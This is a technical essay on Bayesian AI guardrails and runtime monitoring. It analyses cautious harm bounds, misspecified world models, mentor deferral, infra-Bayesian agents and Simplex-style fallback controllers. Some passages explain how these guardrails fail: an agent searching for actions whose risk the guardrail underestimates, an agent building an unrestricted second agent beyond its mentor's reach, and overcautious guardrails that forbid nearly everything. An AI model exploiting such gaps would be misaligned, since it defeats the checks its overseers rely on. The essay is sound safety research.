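The paper's hypotheses are causal models, programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on other facts and on chance. A model is correct if adopting it gives the true probability of everything. The paper requires that at least one correct model exist and that every model have a prior weight above zero. In support, it notes that the models can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules, so such programs can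 express every scientific model known so far.

Ray Solomonoff showed in the 1960s how to give all these programs some weight. Suppose the program for a universal computer, which can run any program, is chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 100-bit program then comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and this is its prior weight. The weights add up to no more than one because no valid program is the beginning of another. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds an agent on a prior of this kind.

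The list therefore includes programs that describe worlds with careless contractors, and worlds in which somebody sells a transmitter that confuses autonomous cars, whether or not anyone has thought of these possibilities.

But the Church–Turing thesis is about calculation, and it doesn't imply that the world follows a program. Every known scientific model is computable, which is good evidence that the world does follow one, but not proof. Even a world with simple laws might not match any program exactly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that almost all real numbers can't be computed by any program. If a joint's yearly chance of failure is one of these numbers, every theory on the list is slightly wrong, though some are wrong by less than a billionth, which is unlikely to matter to a water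 company.

The 2026 paper also requires every future event to come from a causal mechanism that also governs something in the past. This requirement is harder to reconcile with an open-ended world. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which are the same at all times. That is plausible for particles, but nobody can predict traffic by calculating what each particle will do. At the level of drivers and shops, the first sale of the transmitter has no obvious precedent. Even if we treat it as another product launch, past launches give little evidence about what this product does to cars.

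### A predictor inside the world it predicts

The predictor is part of the world it predicts. Bengio and colleagues accept that this causes difficulties, and cite work by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on embedded agency, the study of agents that belong to the environment they reason about. A complete record of the world can't fit inside a computer that is only one part of it, but a theory doesn't have to be a complete record, just as the rules of Go don't have to list every position. The predictor's limited size therefore doesn't exclude the true theory from its hypotheses, but the predictor can't run that theory in full, because it would have to simulate everything, including itself, faster than the world unfolds.

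Self-reference is a more direct threat to realizability. Suppose a guardrail evaluates every theory that runs for at most a billion steps. Evaluating them all takes the guardrail far more than a billion steps. If people react to its answers, a theory that predicts their reactions by rerunning the guardrail exceeds the limit and is excluded. Raising the limit also makes the guardrail slower, so the theory would still exceed it. No program can compute the ideal posterior over every program exactly. If a machine somehow did, a world that contained the machine might match none of the programs.

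The 2026 paper avoids part of this problem by treating each released prediction as an intervention from outside. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a given number, so it doesn't first have to work out which number the system will release. The paper also excludes models in which the predictor's answers influence its own training data.

The system still has to choose a number to release, ideally one that stays correct after people react to it, but sometimes no such number exists. Suppose the water company's managers hire tankers whenever the published chance of a shortage is above 50 percent. With tankers the chance is 10 percent, and without them it is 90 percent. Any forecast above 50 percent is too high, and any other forecast is too low. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest a number that comes close to minimising the error. Here that number is about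 50 percent, which is wrong by about 40 percentage points.

### Learners that model one another

Treating the system's own answers as interventions doesn't help with other AI systems that are learning about it while it learns about them. Game theorists have studied this situation since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analysed players who learn each other's strategies over many rounds. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to what the other players actually do. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player has such a prior and responds optimally to their beliefs, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy.

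This condition is surprisingly hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player considers only opponents who cooperate until some round, or until the other side defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these opponents is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's list includes the other's actual strategy. If the lists also include tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply to the larger mixture is no longer on them.

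In this example, a longer list of hypotheses no longer contains the true one, because the players choose their strategies in response to what is on the list. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents that are part of each other's environment can't both meet this requirement.

Wyeth and colleagues review several proofs that the difficulty is general. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young consider a game in which two players each choose a side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides have exactly the same expected value. If every payoff includes a tiny random amount, the values are practically never equal, so both players choose predictably. But if either learned to predict the other, the loser would have a reason to switch.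 Foster and Young conclude that rational players almost never learn to predict each other in such a game.

Leike and colleagues get around these results with an imaginary device described in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Programs that predict one another by simulation can loop forever, and a program that could always predict itself could do the opposite of its prediction. A reflective oracle tells a program whether any program, including itself, has more than a given chance of producing some output. If the chance exactly equals the given one, the oracle may answer at random. A program that asks what it is likely to do and then does the opposite gets a random answer, so it produces each output with probability one half and there is no contradiction.

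With such an oracle, the list can contain every ordinary computable strategy and the best replies to mixtures of everything on the list. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that a Bayesian agent with this list has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people behind the 2016 solution, write that the earlier work did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly, and they supply a new proof.

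This refutes the claim that learners who model each other can never all have the true theory among their hypotheses. But all of them must consult the same oracle, and no program can compute it. A program can produce a series of answers that gradually approach the oracle's, but it can't compute how close they are. A guardrail that must decide today whether the company may raise the pressure can't rely on such answers.

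Bayesian guardrails have one advantage over the players in these games because they don't have to predict the agent they check. A theory can take the agent's actions as given and predict only their results. But the guardrail still has to predict how people, and any AI systems they use, will respond to those actions.

### Theories that nobody can find

A theory can also be on the list but practically impossible to find. Suppose an intruder's software opens a valve on days determined by a well-known cipher with a secret 128-bit key. The true theory is the cipher plus the key, which is a fairly short program. After a year or so of records, the exact posterior would strongly favour it, because almost every other key would give the wrong days. But if the cipher is good, no known method finds the key much faster than trying up to 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A neural network that approximates the posterior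 would almost certainly treat the days as random.

The 2026 paper describes the exact posterior as an intractable ideal. To get closer to it, a second network, the Explainer, proposes a small set of relevant hypotheses for each question, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. In practice, the answer depends on whether the Explainer proposes the hypotheses that matter, and the Church–Turing thesis is no reason to expect that it will.

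### What breadth costs

Even with unlimited computing power, a broad list of hypotheses would make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the shortest true program is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, and the company tolerates a δ of 0.01. The cut-off α must then be below 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³³. A rival theory with the same prior weight can still block actions until the data favour the true theory over it by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁷.

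If half of the weekly inspections find a leak, it would take about 145 weeks to remove a rival theory that predicts leaks in 10 percent of them. It would take about 7,000 years to remove one that predicts leaks in 49 percent. The true theory of a town's water system is likely to be much longer than 100 bits. If it were 10,000 bits long, or 1,250 characters, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰¹².

No amount of past data can remove a rival like theory D, which predicted a burst next Tuesday and otherwise agreed with theory A. A suitable α could remove D because D's prior weight was tiny, but when the list of hypotheses contains all programs, α has to be tiny as well.

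Suppose the true theory has nearly all the posterior weight, and a rival consists of the true theory plus an exception that takes k bits to describe. The rival's weight is then about 2⁻ᵏ, so with α just below 8 × 10⁻³³, it stays in the cautious set if k is 106 or less. More generally, with a δ of 0.01, a rival stays if its exception is at most about six bits longer than the whole true theory. A complete theory of a water system is far longer than the exception "raising the pressure next Tuesday will burst the main", so a rival with that exception stays, as do rivals with similar exceptions for other days and other actions. If prior weight depends only on length and α is small enough to keep the true theory in the set, the guardrail will forbid practically everything.

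This is a serious problem for the defence of realizability, because its supporters can't use a list of all programs to show that the truth is included and then a much shorter list to show that the guardrail would permit useful work. They could change the prior to give arbitrary exceptions much less weight than their length alone would. Requiring the past and future to share the same mechanisms excludes theories whose laws change on Tuesday, but one can rewrite such a theory as a single unchanging law that takes the date as an input. A prior strict enough to exclude that version too might also exclude real changes, such as a contractor fitting a new valve on Tuesday.

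The posterior-weighted average handles these rivals better, because a theory with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ hardly affects it, however alarming the theory's prediction. But the average lacks the cautious bound's guarantee, and it was far too low in the burst-pipe example.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off in their 2024 paper with a simulated slot machine that can explode. It has ten arms, each with ten features that are on or off at random. The agent can see the features but not the string of ten zeros and ones that determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features that are on, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible strings corresponds to a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight. The agent updates the weights after every reward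 and favours arms with a high expected reward.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

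They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, which reject an arm if its estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit. The first guardrail uses the true string, which a real guardrail wouldn't know. The second uses the posterior-weighted average, and the third uses the cautious bound. The fourth uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, although the proof behind that rule assumes independent data and this agent's data aren't independent.

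| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True string | Almost none with a low limit; many with a limit of 10 percent | Generally higher than with the average when the limit is higher |
| Posterior-weighted average | None with a low limit; frequent with a higher one | Generally lower than with the true string when the limit is higher |
| Cautious bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail rejects almost every arm |
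| Cautious bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average, sometimes less and sometimes more |
| Cautious bound, α near 1 | Frequent, because the guardrail rarely rejects an arm | Higher up to a point; with a limit of 10 percent, early deaths start to reduce it |
| Largest product | About as cautious as the cautious bound with a low α | About as cautious as the cautious bound with a low α |

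Both extremes result from how the cautious set works. Before the first reward, all 1,024 theories have the same weight, so if α is below 1/1,024, the set contains all of them. For an arm with five features on, some theories predict that all five add to the reward, for an average of 5. The threshold is about 4, so the guardrail rejects the arm. With α at 0.1, the set contains only ten theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, so it probably excludes the true one.

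The theorem guarantees that the cautious bound is at least as high as the true risk with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. This minimum probability is about 90 percent when α is 0.0001 and 49 percent when α is 0.0005. It falls to zero when α reaches 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing at or above that value. The theorem therefore supports the guardrail only when α is very low, which is also where the guardrail was most restrictive.

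Bengio and colleagues also checked the estimates in another 10,000 episodes, in which the agent chose arms at random and no rejection or explosion could end an episode early. With a larger α, the cautious bound exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, for which a guardrail matters less.

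This was a very favourable test of realizability. The true theory was certain to be among the hypotheses, its prior weight was known, and the computer could update the probabilities of all 1,024 theories. The results show that including the true theory is not enough to make a guardrail useful.

### Deferring to a mentor

If a guardrail rejects nearly everything, the company could hand the rejected decisions to someone it trusts. The 2024 paper proposes limiting overcaution this way, with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and cites a 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter, *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent in that work as planning with pessimistic world models and sometimes asking a mentor to act. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, but they did not prove how long this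 takes.

Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their own agent therefore leaves such exploration to one or more mentors. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is very large. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new can improve them only slightly but, according to its prior, could bring a reward of −L.

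Suppose nobody has ever raised the pressure above 9 bar, and the agent considers doing so. Its prior includes programs that agree with all the past data but give a reward of −L forever once the pressure passes 9 bar. These are rivals like theory D, which no past data can exclude. If they have a combined posterior weight of p, the expected value of raising the pressure is at most 1 − p(L + 1). If L is large enough, this is −1 or less, so the agent lets a mentor choose the next action.

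The weight p depends on the number of bits, K, needed to write a program that recognises the event. L has to be at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant. The agent will then never cause the event before a mentor has. The agent also hands over control at random moments to learn from what the mentors do. The chance of this is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

The proof of this safety result only needs the prior to be broad enough to include the alarming programs. The true environment doesn't have to be on the list. In this respect the result is stronger than the cautious bound, but it guarantees only that the agent won't be the first to cause an event of a certain kind, and gives no probability of harm. The proof that the agent performs well does assume that the true environment has a positive prior weight and that real rewards are never negative.

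Breadth has a drawback here too, because each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the agent needs, and a larger L makes the agent more timid. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the average number of times the agent defers for safety is at most L × ln(1/w) ÷ (1 − γ), where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. For an event of only 20 bits, with a w of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a γ of 0.99 and the generous assumption that C is zero, the limit is about 7 billion deferrals, or 230 years at one per second. For an event of 100 bits, it is about 10³⁴ deferrals.

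These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might defer far less often. The proof about performance doesn't show whether it would, because with an L of about a million, as in the 20-bit example, its bound on lost performance exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken more than 10³⁸ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether the agent can be both safe and useful. They can't run the agent exactly as they define it, because no program can compute its prior.

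The safety result also depends heavily on the mentors. They must always know a safe action, even when they take over partway through something the agent or another mentor started, but they don't have to recognise every possible catastrophe. A program must also be able to detect the event from the agent's own actions and observations, so the result would not cover a slow leak that no sensor registers. If the agent builds a second agent without these restrictions, a mentor who takes control of the first may be unable to stop the second.

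The agent also avoids new things, whether good or bad. If a repair requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent won't be the first to carry it out. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. They cite Dalrymple and colleagues for this verification, but its guarantee is also conditional, and the agent's safety would then depend on it.

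## What happens to the bound when the true theory is missing

Bayesian updating follows the same rule when no theory on the list is true. The weights still add up to one, so a theory that predicts the data badly can end up with nearly all the weight if the others do even worse.

### The closest theory

When observations are independent, the weight usually moves to the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If p is the true probability of a possible observation and q is the probability that a theory gives it, the divergence is

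D = the sum, over all possible observations, of p × ln(p ÷ q).

A theory's divergence from the truth, measured in nats, is zero if the theory gets every probability right and positive otherwise. On average, each observation shifts the log odds between two theories towards the one with the smaller divergence, by the difference between the two divergences. Given enough data, the odds will therefore strongly favour that theory even if the difference is small.

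In the 1960s, Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of theories. The set can have several members, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proved that the posterior also concentrates near the closest theories in much larger families. The proof requires independent observations, enough prior weight near the closest theory, a limit on the complexity of the family, and at least one theory that allows for everything that can happen. Reassuringly, the paper also shows that a statistician who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors can still find the right curve when the errors follow another distribution. But Ramamoorthi, Sriram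 and Martin's *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which prior weight near the closest theory is not sufficient on its own.

Bengio and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that if the true theory is missing, the theories closest to it can take its place in the result for independent data. The bound on harm doesn't carry over so easily, because it would then limit the harm that the closest theory predicts, which may be far below the true risk.

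An appendix to the same paper describes a posterior that never settles. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one false theory odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one over the other. Later tosses will almost surely keep reversing those odds forever. With an α of 0.001, a lead of 18 heads or tails is enough to exclude the less probable theory from the cautious set. If an action is safe under one theory but not the other, the guardrail will allow it in some periods and forbid it in others, although the coin has not changed.

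Observations that depend on one another can cause worse trouble. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and starts with every bias equally likely. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner's forecast probability of heads approaches one half, which misses the pattern but gets the share of heads right. If the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the forecast swings between about one third and two thirds forever. The learner is most confident in each side at the end of its run, just before a longer run of the other side.

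### Close on the data, wrong about harm

Suppose the town's demand for water peaks before eight in the morning on 60 percent of days, independently of other days, and the water company records each day whether it does. The agent that runs the pumps now proposes to switch on a new pump, which has a 20 percent chance of bursting the main. The company's list contains two theories with equal prior weights, and both are false.

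| | Chance of an early peak | Divergence per day, in nats | Chance that the new pump bursts the main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Theory A | 0.58 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| Theory B | 0.50 | 0.0201 | 0.30 |

Theory A has an expected advantage of about 0.0193 nats per day. After 1,000 days, the expected log-odds in its favour are about 19.3, which corresponds to odds of 240 million to one. With an α of 0.001, B leaves the cautious set when the odds pass 999 to one, typically after about a year. By day 1,000, the chance that B has left the set is over 99 percent. The cautious bound is then 0.0001, while the true risk is 2,000 times as high.

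In the first months the bound was 0.30, above the true risk. The company's guardrail became dangerous because it learned. A smaller α would only delay this. With α at one in a billion, B would typically last about three years.

The record of early peaks contains no information about the new pump. It affects the bound only because each theory combines a claim about peaks with a claim about the pump, and A keeps its weight because of its claim about peaks. Even if A's divergence were zero, its estimate for the pump would be no more trustworthy. In general, a theory's accuracy on past data does not limit its error in situations the data do not cover.

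Direct evidence about the pump would help, but slowly. A burst is 3,000 times as probable under B as under A, so if the company switched on the pump after 1,000 days and the main then burst, the odds of A over B would fall from about 240 million to one to about 81,000 to one. B would still be outside the cautious set, and only a second burst would bring it back in. Until then, the guardrail would go on reporting a risk of 0.0001 and would let the agent try again once the main had been repaired.

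The company could add a theory that combines A's estimate for the peaks with B's estimate for the pump. This theory would fit the records exactly as well as A, so with enough prior weight it would stay in the set and keep the bound at 0.30. This is one reason to want bounds that work with partial theories, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. Someone would still have to include a sufficiently pessimistic claim about the pump.

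The 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues doesn't help here, because a predictor that gave 0.0001 for the pump would be accurate relative to the posterior.

### Regression that gets worse with more data

The posterior can also fail to concentrate on the closest theory. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this with a simple simulation in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to normally distributed noise with mean zero. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The learner had to predict y from x.

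The learner's theories were polynomial curves of various degrees, each with the same amount of noise at every x. None was true, because half the points had no noise. But the closest theory was the flat line y = 0, which is the right curve, and it had substantial prior weight. The noiseless points lie exactly on that line, so they should make the problem easier.

They made it much harder. In the main experiments, which used several independent inputs instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models as the data increased, and its predictions were poor. In the polynomial version, with 100 points and degrees up to 50, the learner fitted a curve that followed the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner only on the noisy points, it did very well. With a single large model instead of a choice among many, the posterior eventually found the right answer, but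 it needed far more data than it would have needed with a correct model.

They trace the failure to the score Bayesian updating uses, which is the logarithm of the probability a theory gave to the data. A weighted average of many wrong curves can score better than the closest single theory, because the average is a distribution that isn't on the list. Updating then favours the average, even though it predicts y less accurately.

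Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a tempered posterior. They raise the probability of the data under each theory to a power η, then multiply the theory's prior weight by the result. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by checking predictions against the data as they arrive. It picked about 0.4 in the polynomial example and performed well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was hardly worse than ordinary updating and sometimes better. They add that whether real data cause failures like this one needs further study.

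The 2024 bound would still hold with tempering if the true theory is on the list. The proof requires the ratio of a rival's probability for the next observation to the true probability to average at most one. If it does, so does that ratio raised to any power between 0 and 1. The true theory's weight therefore has the same lower bound as it does without tempering, although more rivals stay in consideration and the guardrail is more cautious.

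But tempering only delays the problem with the new pump. With η at 0.4, B would typically leave the cautious set after about 900 days instead of 360. The posterior still moves to A, because A really is the closer theory.

A different prior may not help either, because the problem is sometimes the averaging itself. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports that for some sets of theories, every weighted average can fall behind the best theory in the set by a fixed amount per observation, forever, while a predictor that isn't a weighted average keeps up.

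### Does the bound degrade gracefully?

According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the guarantee is void when realizability fails, with "no graceful degradation." This claim is too strong mathematically.

Suppose the list includes a theory T that is false but not too far off, meaning that the true probability of any sequence of observations is at most M times its probability under T. If α is below δ times T's prior weight, then the probability under T that T ever leaves the cautious set is at most δ. The factor M applies to every sequence in which T leaves, so the true probability that T ever leaves is at most Mδ. If M is 100 and δ is 0.0001, this is at most 1 percent. The company can protect itself against a moderate error by choosing a smaller α, but this makes the guardrail more cautious.

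M stays finite forever only if T is a weighted average that gives the truth a weight of at least 1/M, which is a slightly different form of realizability. If T makes a small error every day, M grows exponentially with the number of observations. For theory A, the worst case is an unbroken run of early peaks, each 1.034 times as probable under the truth as under A. After 1,000 of them, M is about 5 × 10¹⁴.

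Such a run is practically impossible, so we can allow for exceptions. If ε is the true probability that the ratio exceeds M by a given day, the chance that T has left the set by then is at most Mδ + ε. For A after 1,000 days, with M = 100 and δ = 0.0001, ε is about 0.2 percent and the bound is about 1.2 percent. This is a useful guarantee even though the theory is false, but it doesn't last, because the typical ratio grows from about 2 after 1,000 observations to about 4,000 after 10,000 and 10³⁶ after 100,000. At one observation a day, the guarantee stays useful to the company for several years. A system that reads a sensor every second would reach 100,000 observations in little more than a day.

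All this only keeps A in the cautious set. The bound also requires A to predict at least as much harm as the true theory does for the action the agent proposes. A underestimates the pump's risk by a factor of 2,000, and the company would have a 98.8 percent chance of keeping it. Multiplying the bound by 2,000 would correct for this, but only someone who already knew the true risk would know the factor.

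Theorists who study learning agents face a similar obstacle. Some of their results tolerate a wrong model by adding a term that grows with the model's distance from the real environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that this typically requires the model to be a good approximation everywhere, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions. A model of a water main might be excellent at ordinary pressures but useless at the new pump's pressure. The note's verdict is therefore close to right for new actions but too harsh for familiar ones, where a false theory could not have gone far wrong.

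### Assuming less about the world

A model that makes weaker claims is more likely to be true. Ammann defends sound but inexact world models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. These models would overapproximate reality, allowing for everything that can happen and perhaps more. They would express some uncertainty as ordinary probabilities. Elsewhere they would leave open which of several distributions applies, without assigning them weights.

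For the new pump, such a model might put the chance of a burst somewhere between 0 and 0.25. The real chance, 0.20, lies in this range, so the upper end is a correct bound. The model can provide this bound without a true theory of the main, but its range must include the true risk, and the guardrail has to act as if the risk were at the upper end. If the company rejects anything above 0.01, it will reject every pump whose range extends past 0.01, even if most of them are harmless.

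A model that included no claim about the pump would have to allow any probability from 0 to 1, so its bound would be vacuous. Any useful range therefore depends on a claim about the pump, and the record of early peaks can't support that claim. Engineers might support it by comparing the highest pressure the pump can produce with the pressure the pipe can withstand. As with the relief valve, this requires far less than a complete theory of the main.

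An approximation can work well without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber. The designers approximated it with three springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann notes that this model has no certified limit on its error. Real balls could behave in ways that the springs don't allow for, and a bound on harm would require proof that this doesn't happen.

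Appel and Kosoy study agents that learn which of these weaker models to rely on. Each model assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over what happens next, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. In each round, the actual distribution may be any member of the set, even the worst one for the agent, and may depend on what the agent did earlier. A model counts as true if the actual distribution always lies in its set, so several models can be true at once. For a self-driving car, a model could give fairly precise probabilities for the motion of vehicles and wide ranges for the habits of individual drivers.

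Every model has a guaranteed value, the highest average reward the agent can secure whichever distributions the environment picks. Appel and Kosoy prove limits on the agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best value that any true model guarantees. In two special cases, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. They don't have an efficient algorithm that achieves this.

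This is progress on misspecification, since no model has to describe the world completely. But a limit on regret can still allow serious harm. Ignoring constants, if the limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the agent can lose 100 rounds' worth of reward over 10,000 rounds, which leaves room for a hundred disasters while it learns. The water company can't safely find out by experiment which claims about the pump are true.

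### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that combines such sets with a prior. Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021) using the example of an infinite sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero corresponds to the set of all distributions with that property, so it leaves the odd-numbered bits completely open. An ordinary Bayesian would have to average over the possibilities and so make a definite forecast for the odd bits too, even though those bits might follow a rule too complicated for any computer. The infra-Bayesian agent gives weights to such hypotheses and evaluates each one by its worst case. Kosoy says that if the real world lies in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it.

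The bound therefore still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which some hypothesis on the list describes a true property of the world. That property must also be informative about harm, because if it allows the harm, the worst case includes it.

Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks Bob one of them. Bob can decline to bet, or answer and win $1.10 if he is right and lose $1 if he is wrong. He expects to gain 5 cents on average by betting. But Omega knows the answers and what Bob would reply, and it asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would answer both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian bettor considers every way Omega might choose the question, finds that betting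 loses money on average in the worst case, and declines. A guardrail is in Bob's position if the agent it checks can search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

However, worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour the cautious action. Suppose the company has to decide what to do if an inspection finds a leak. It can shut the main, which is worth 0.5, or keep it running, which is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it bursts. The company considers two distributions without weighting them, and both put the chance of a leak at one half. Under the first, a leaking main that keeps running has an 80 percent chance of bursting, but a main without a leak certainly holds. Under the second, a leaking main certainly holds, but one without a leak certainly bursts.

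| Plan in case of a leak | Value under the first distribution | Value under the second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shut the main | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the inspection, keeping the main running is the better plan. The inspector then finds a leak. If the company updates each distribution separately, the worst case for running the main is 0.2 and the value of shutting it is 0.5, so the company reverses its plan. Infra-Bayesianism avoids such reversals by adding an offset to each distribution, equal to the value of the possibilities the inspection ruled out. The first distribution gets an offset of 0.5, for the half of the cases in which there was no leak and all was well, and the second gets zero. With the offsets included, the comparison is the same as before the inspection, so the company keeps the main running.

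This is a sensible way to stick to a plan. But under one of the two distributions, the main has an 80 percent chance of bursting, and a guardrail meant to limit today's risk should not allow that. The infra-Bayesian guarantee covers the value of the whole plan, so it can't simply replace the cautious bound.

### A first test with simulated agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They tested it on simulated slot machines with two arms.

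In one test, an unknown process resets the chance of a reward each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. If the first arm's chance stayed at 0.7 and the second's at 0.4, the agent would miss out on an average of 0.3 per round and never switch. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance when the agent pulled it. They also concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the second arm too.

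In another test, one arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agents have to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap, with some chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no weights to the safe and risky worlds and considers the worse of the two. The world was risky in 99 percent of the runs.

When 99 percent of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well, but one that put the chance of a risky world at only 1 percent had a rate of 65 percent. When Aryal and colleagues made only 1 percent of the worlds risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, against a rate of 1.5 percent for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the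 Bayesian agent. In a safe world the better arm yields 0.4 more reward per pull on average, so a regret of 39.6 is what an agent would lose by pulling the worse arm 99 times.

These results support worst-case reasoning when a prior is badly wrong, and they show how much it can hurt performance when the danger is rare. They provide little evidence about what happens when the true theory is missing, because every agent in the trap test had the risky world among its hypotheses. If Aryal and colleagues had left it out, the infra-Bayesian agent would have considered only the safe worlds and learned to pull the trapped arm, just as the Bayesian did.

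## Can a failed assumption be noticed before harm is done?

A guardrail whose theories leave out a danger does no harm until the agent proposes an action where that danger matters. That may take years, and in the meantime somebody might notice that the theories are wrong.

### Monitoring and falling back

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues already included the monitor and the more conservative backup controller that Ammann recommends. In the paper's car example, monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's surroundings still hold and hand control to the backup if they don't. The backup follows a smaller set of core safety rules, and its world model assumes less about the surroundings. It has to bring the system to a safe state, because nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car.

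Engineers call a similar arrangement the Simplex architecture. It depends on recoverable states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as states where the backup can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Suppose the water main is safe up to 10 bar, but the pressure can rise by another 0.5 bar after the backup shuts the pump. Then 9.8 bar is safe but not recoverable. If the pressure can also rise by 0.2 bar between one check and the next, the backup has to take over at 9.3 bar.

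In the original design, engineers had to prove in advance that the backup was safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft, and the architecture provably prevents collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version that keeps calculating what the backup would do next and can always revert to the last trajectory it found to be safe. For an aircraft about to hit the ground, the backup can be a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls up.

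Ammann uses this design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer Dickson's complaint that guarantees will cover only short periods. The verifier would only have to prove repeatedly that the system will still be recoverable a couple of time steps later, rather than prove that the AI's plan is safe forever.

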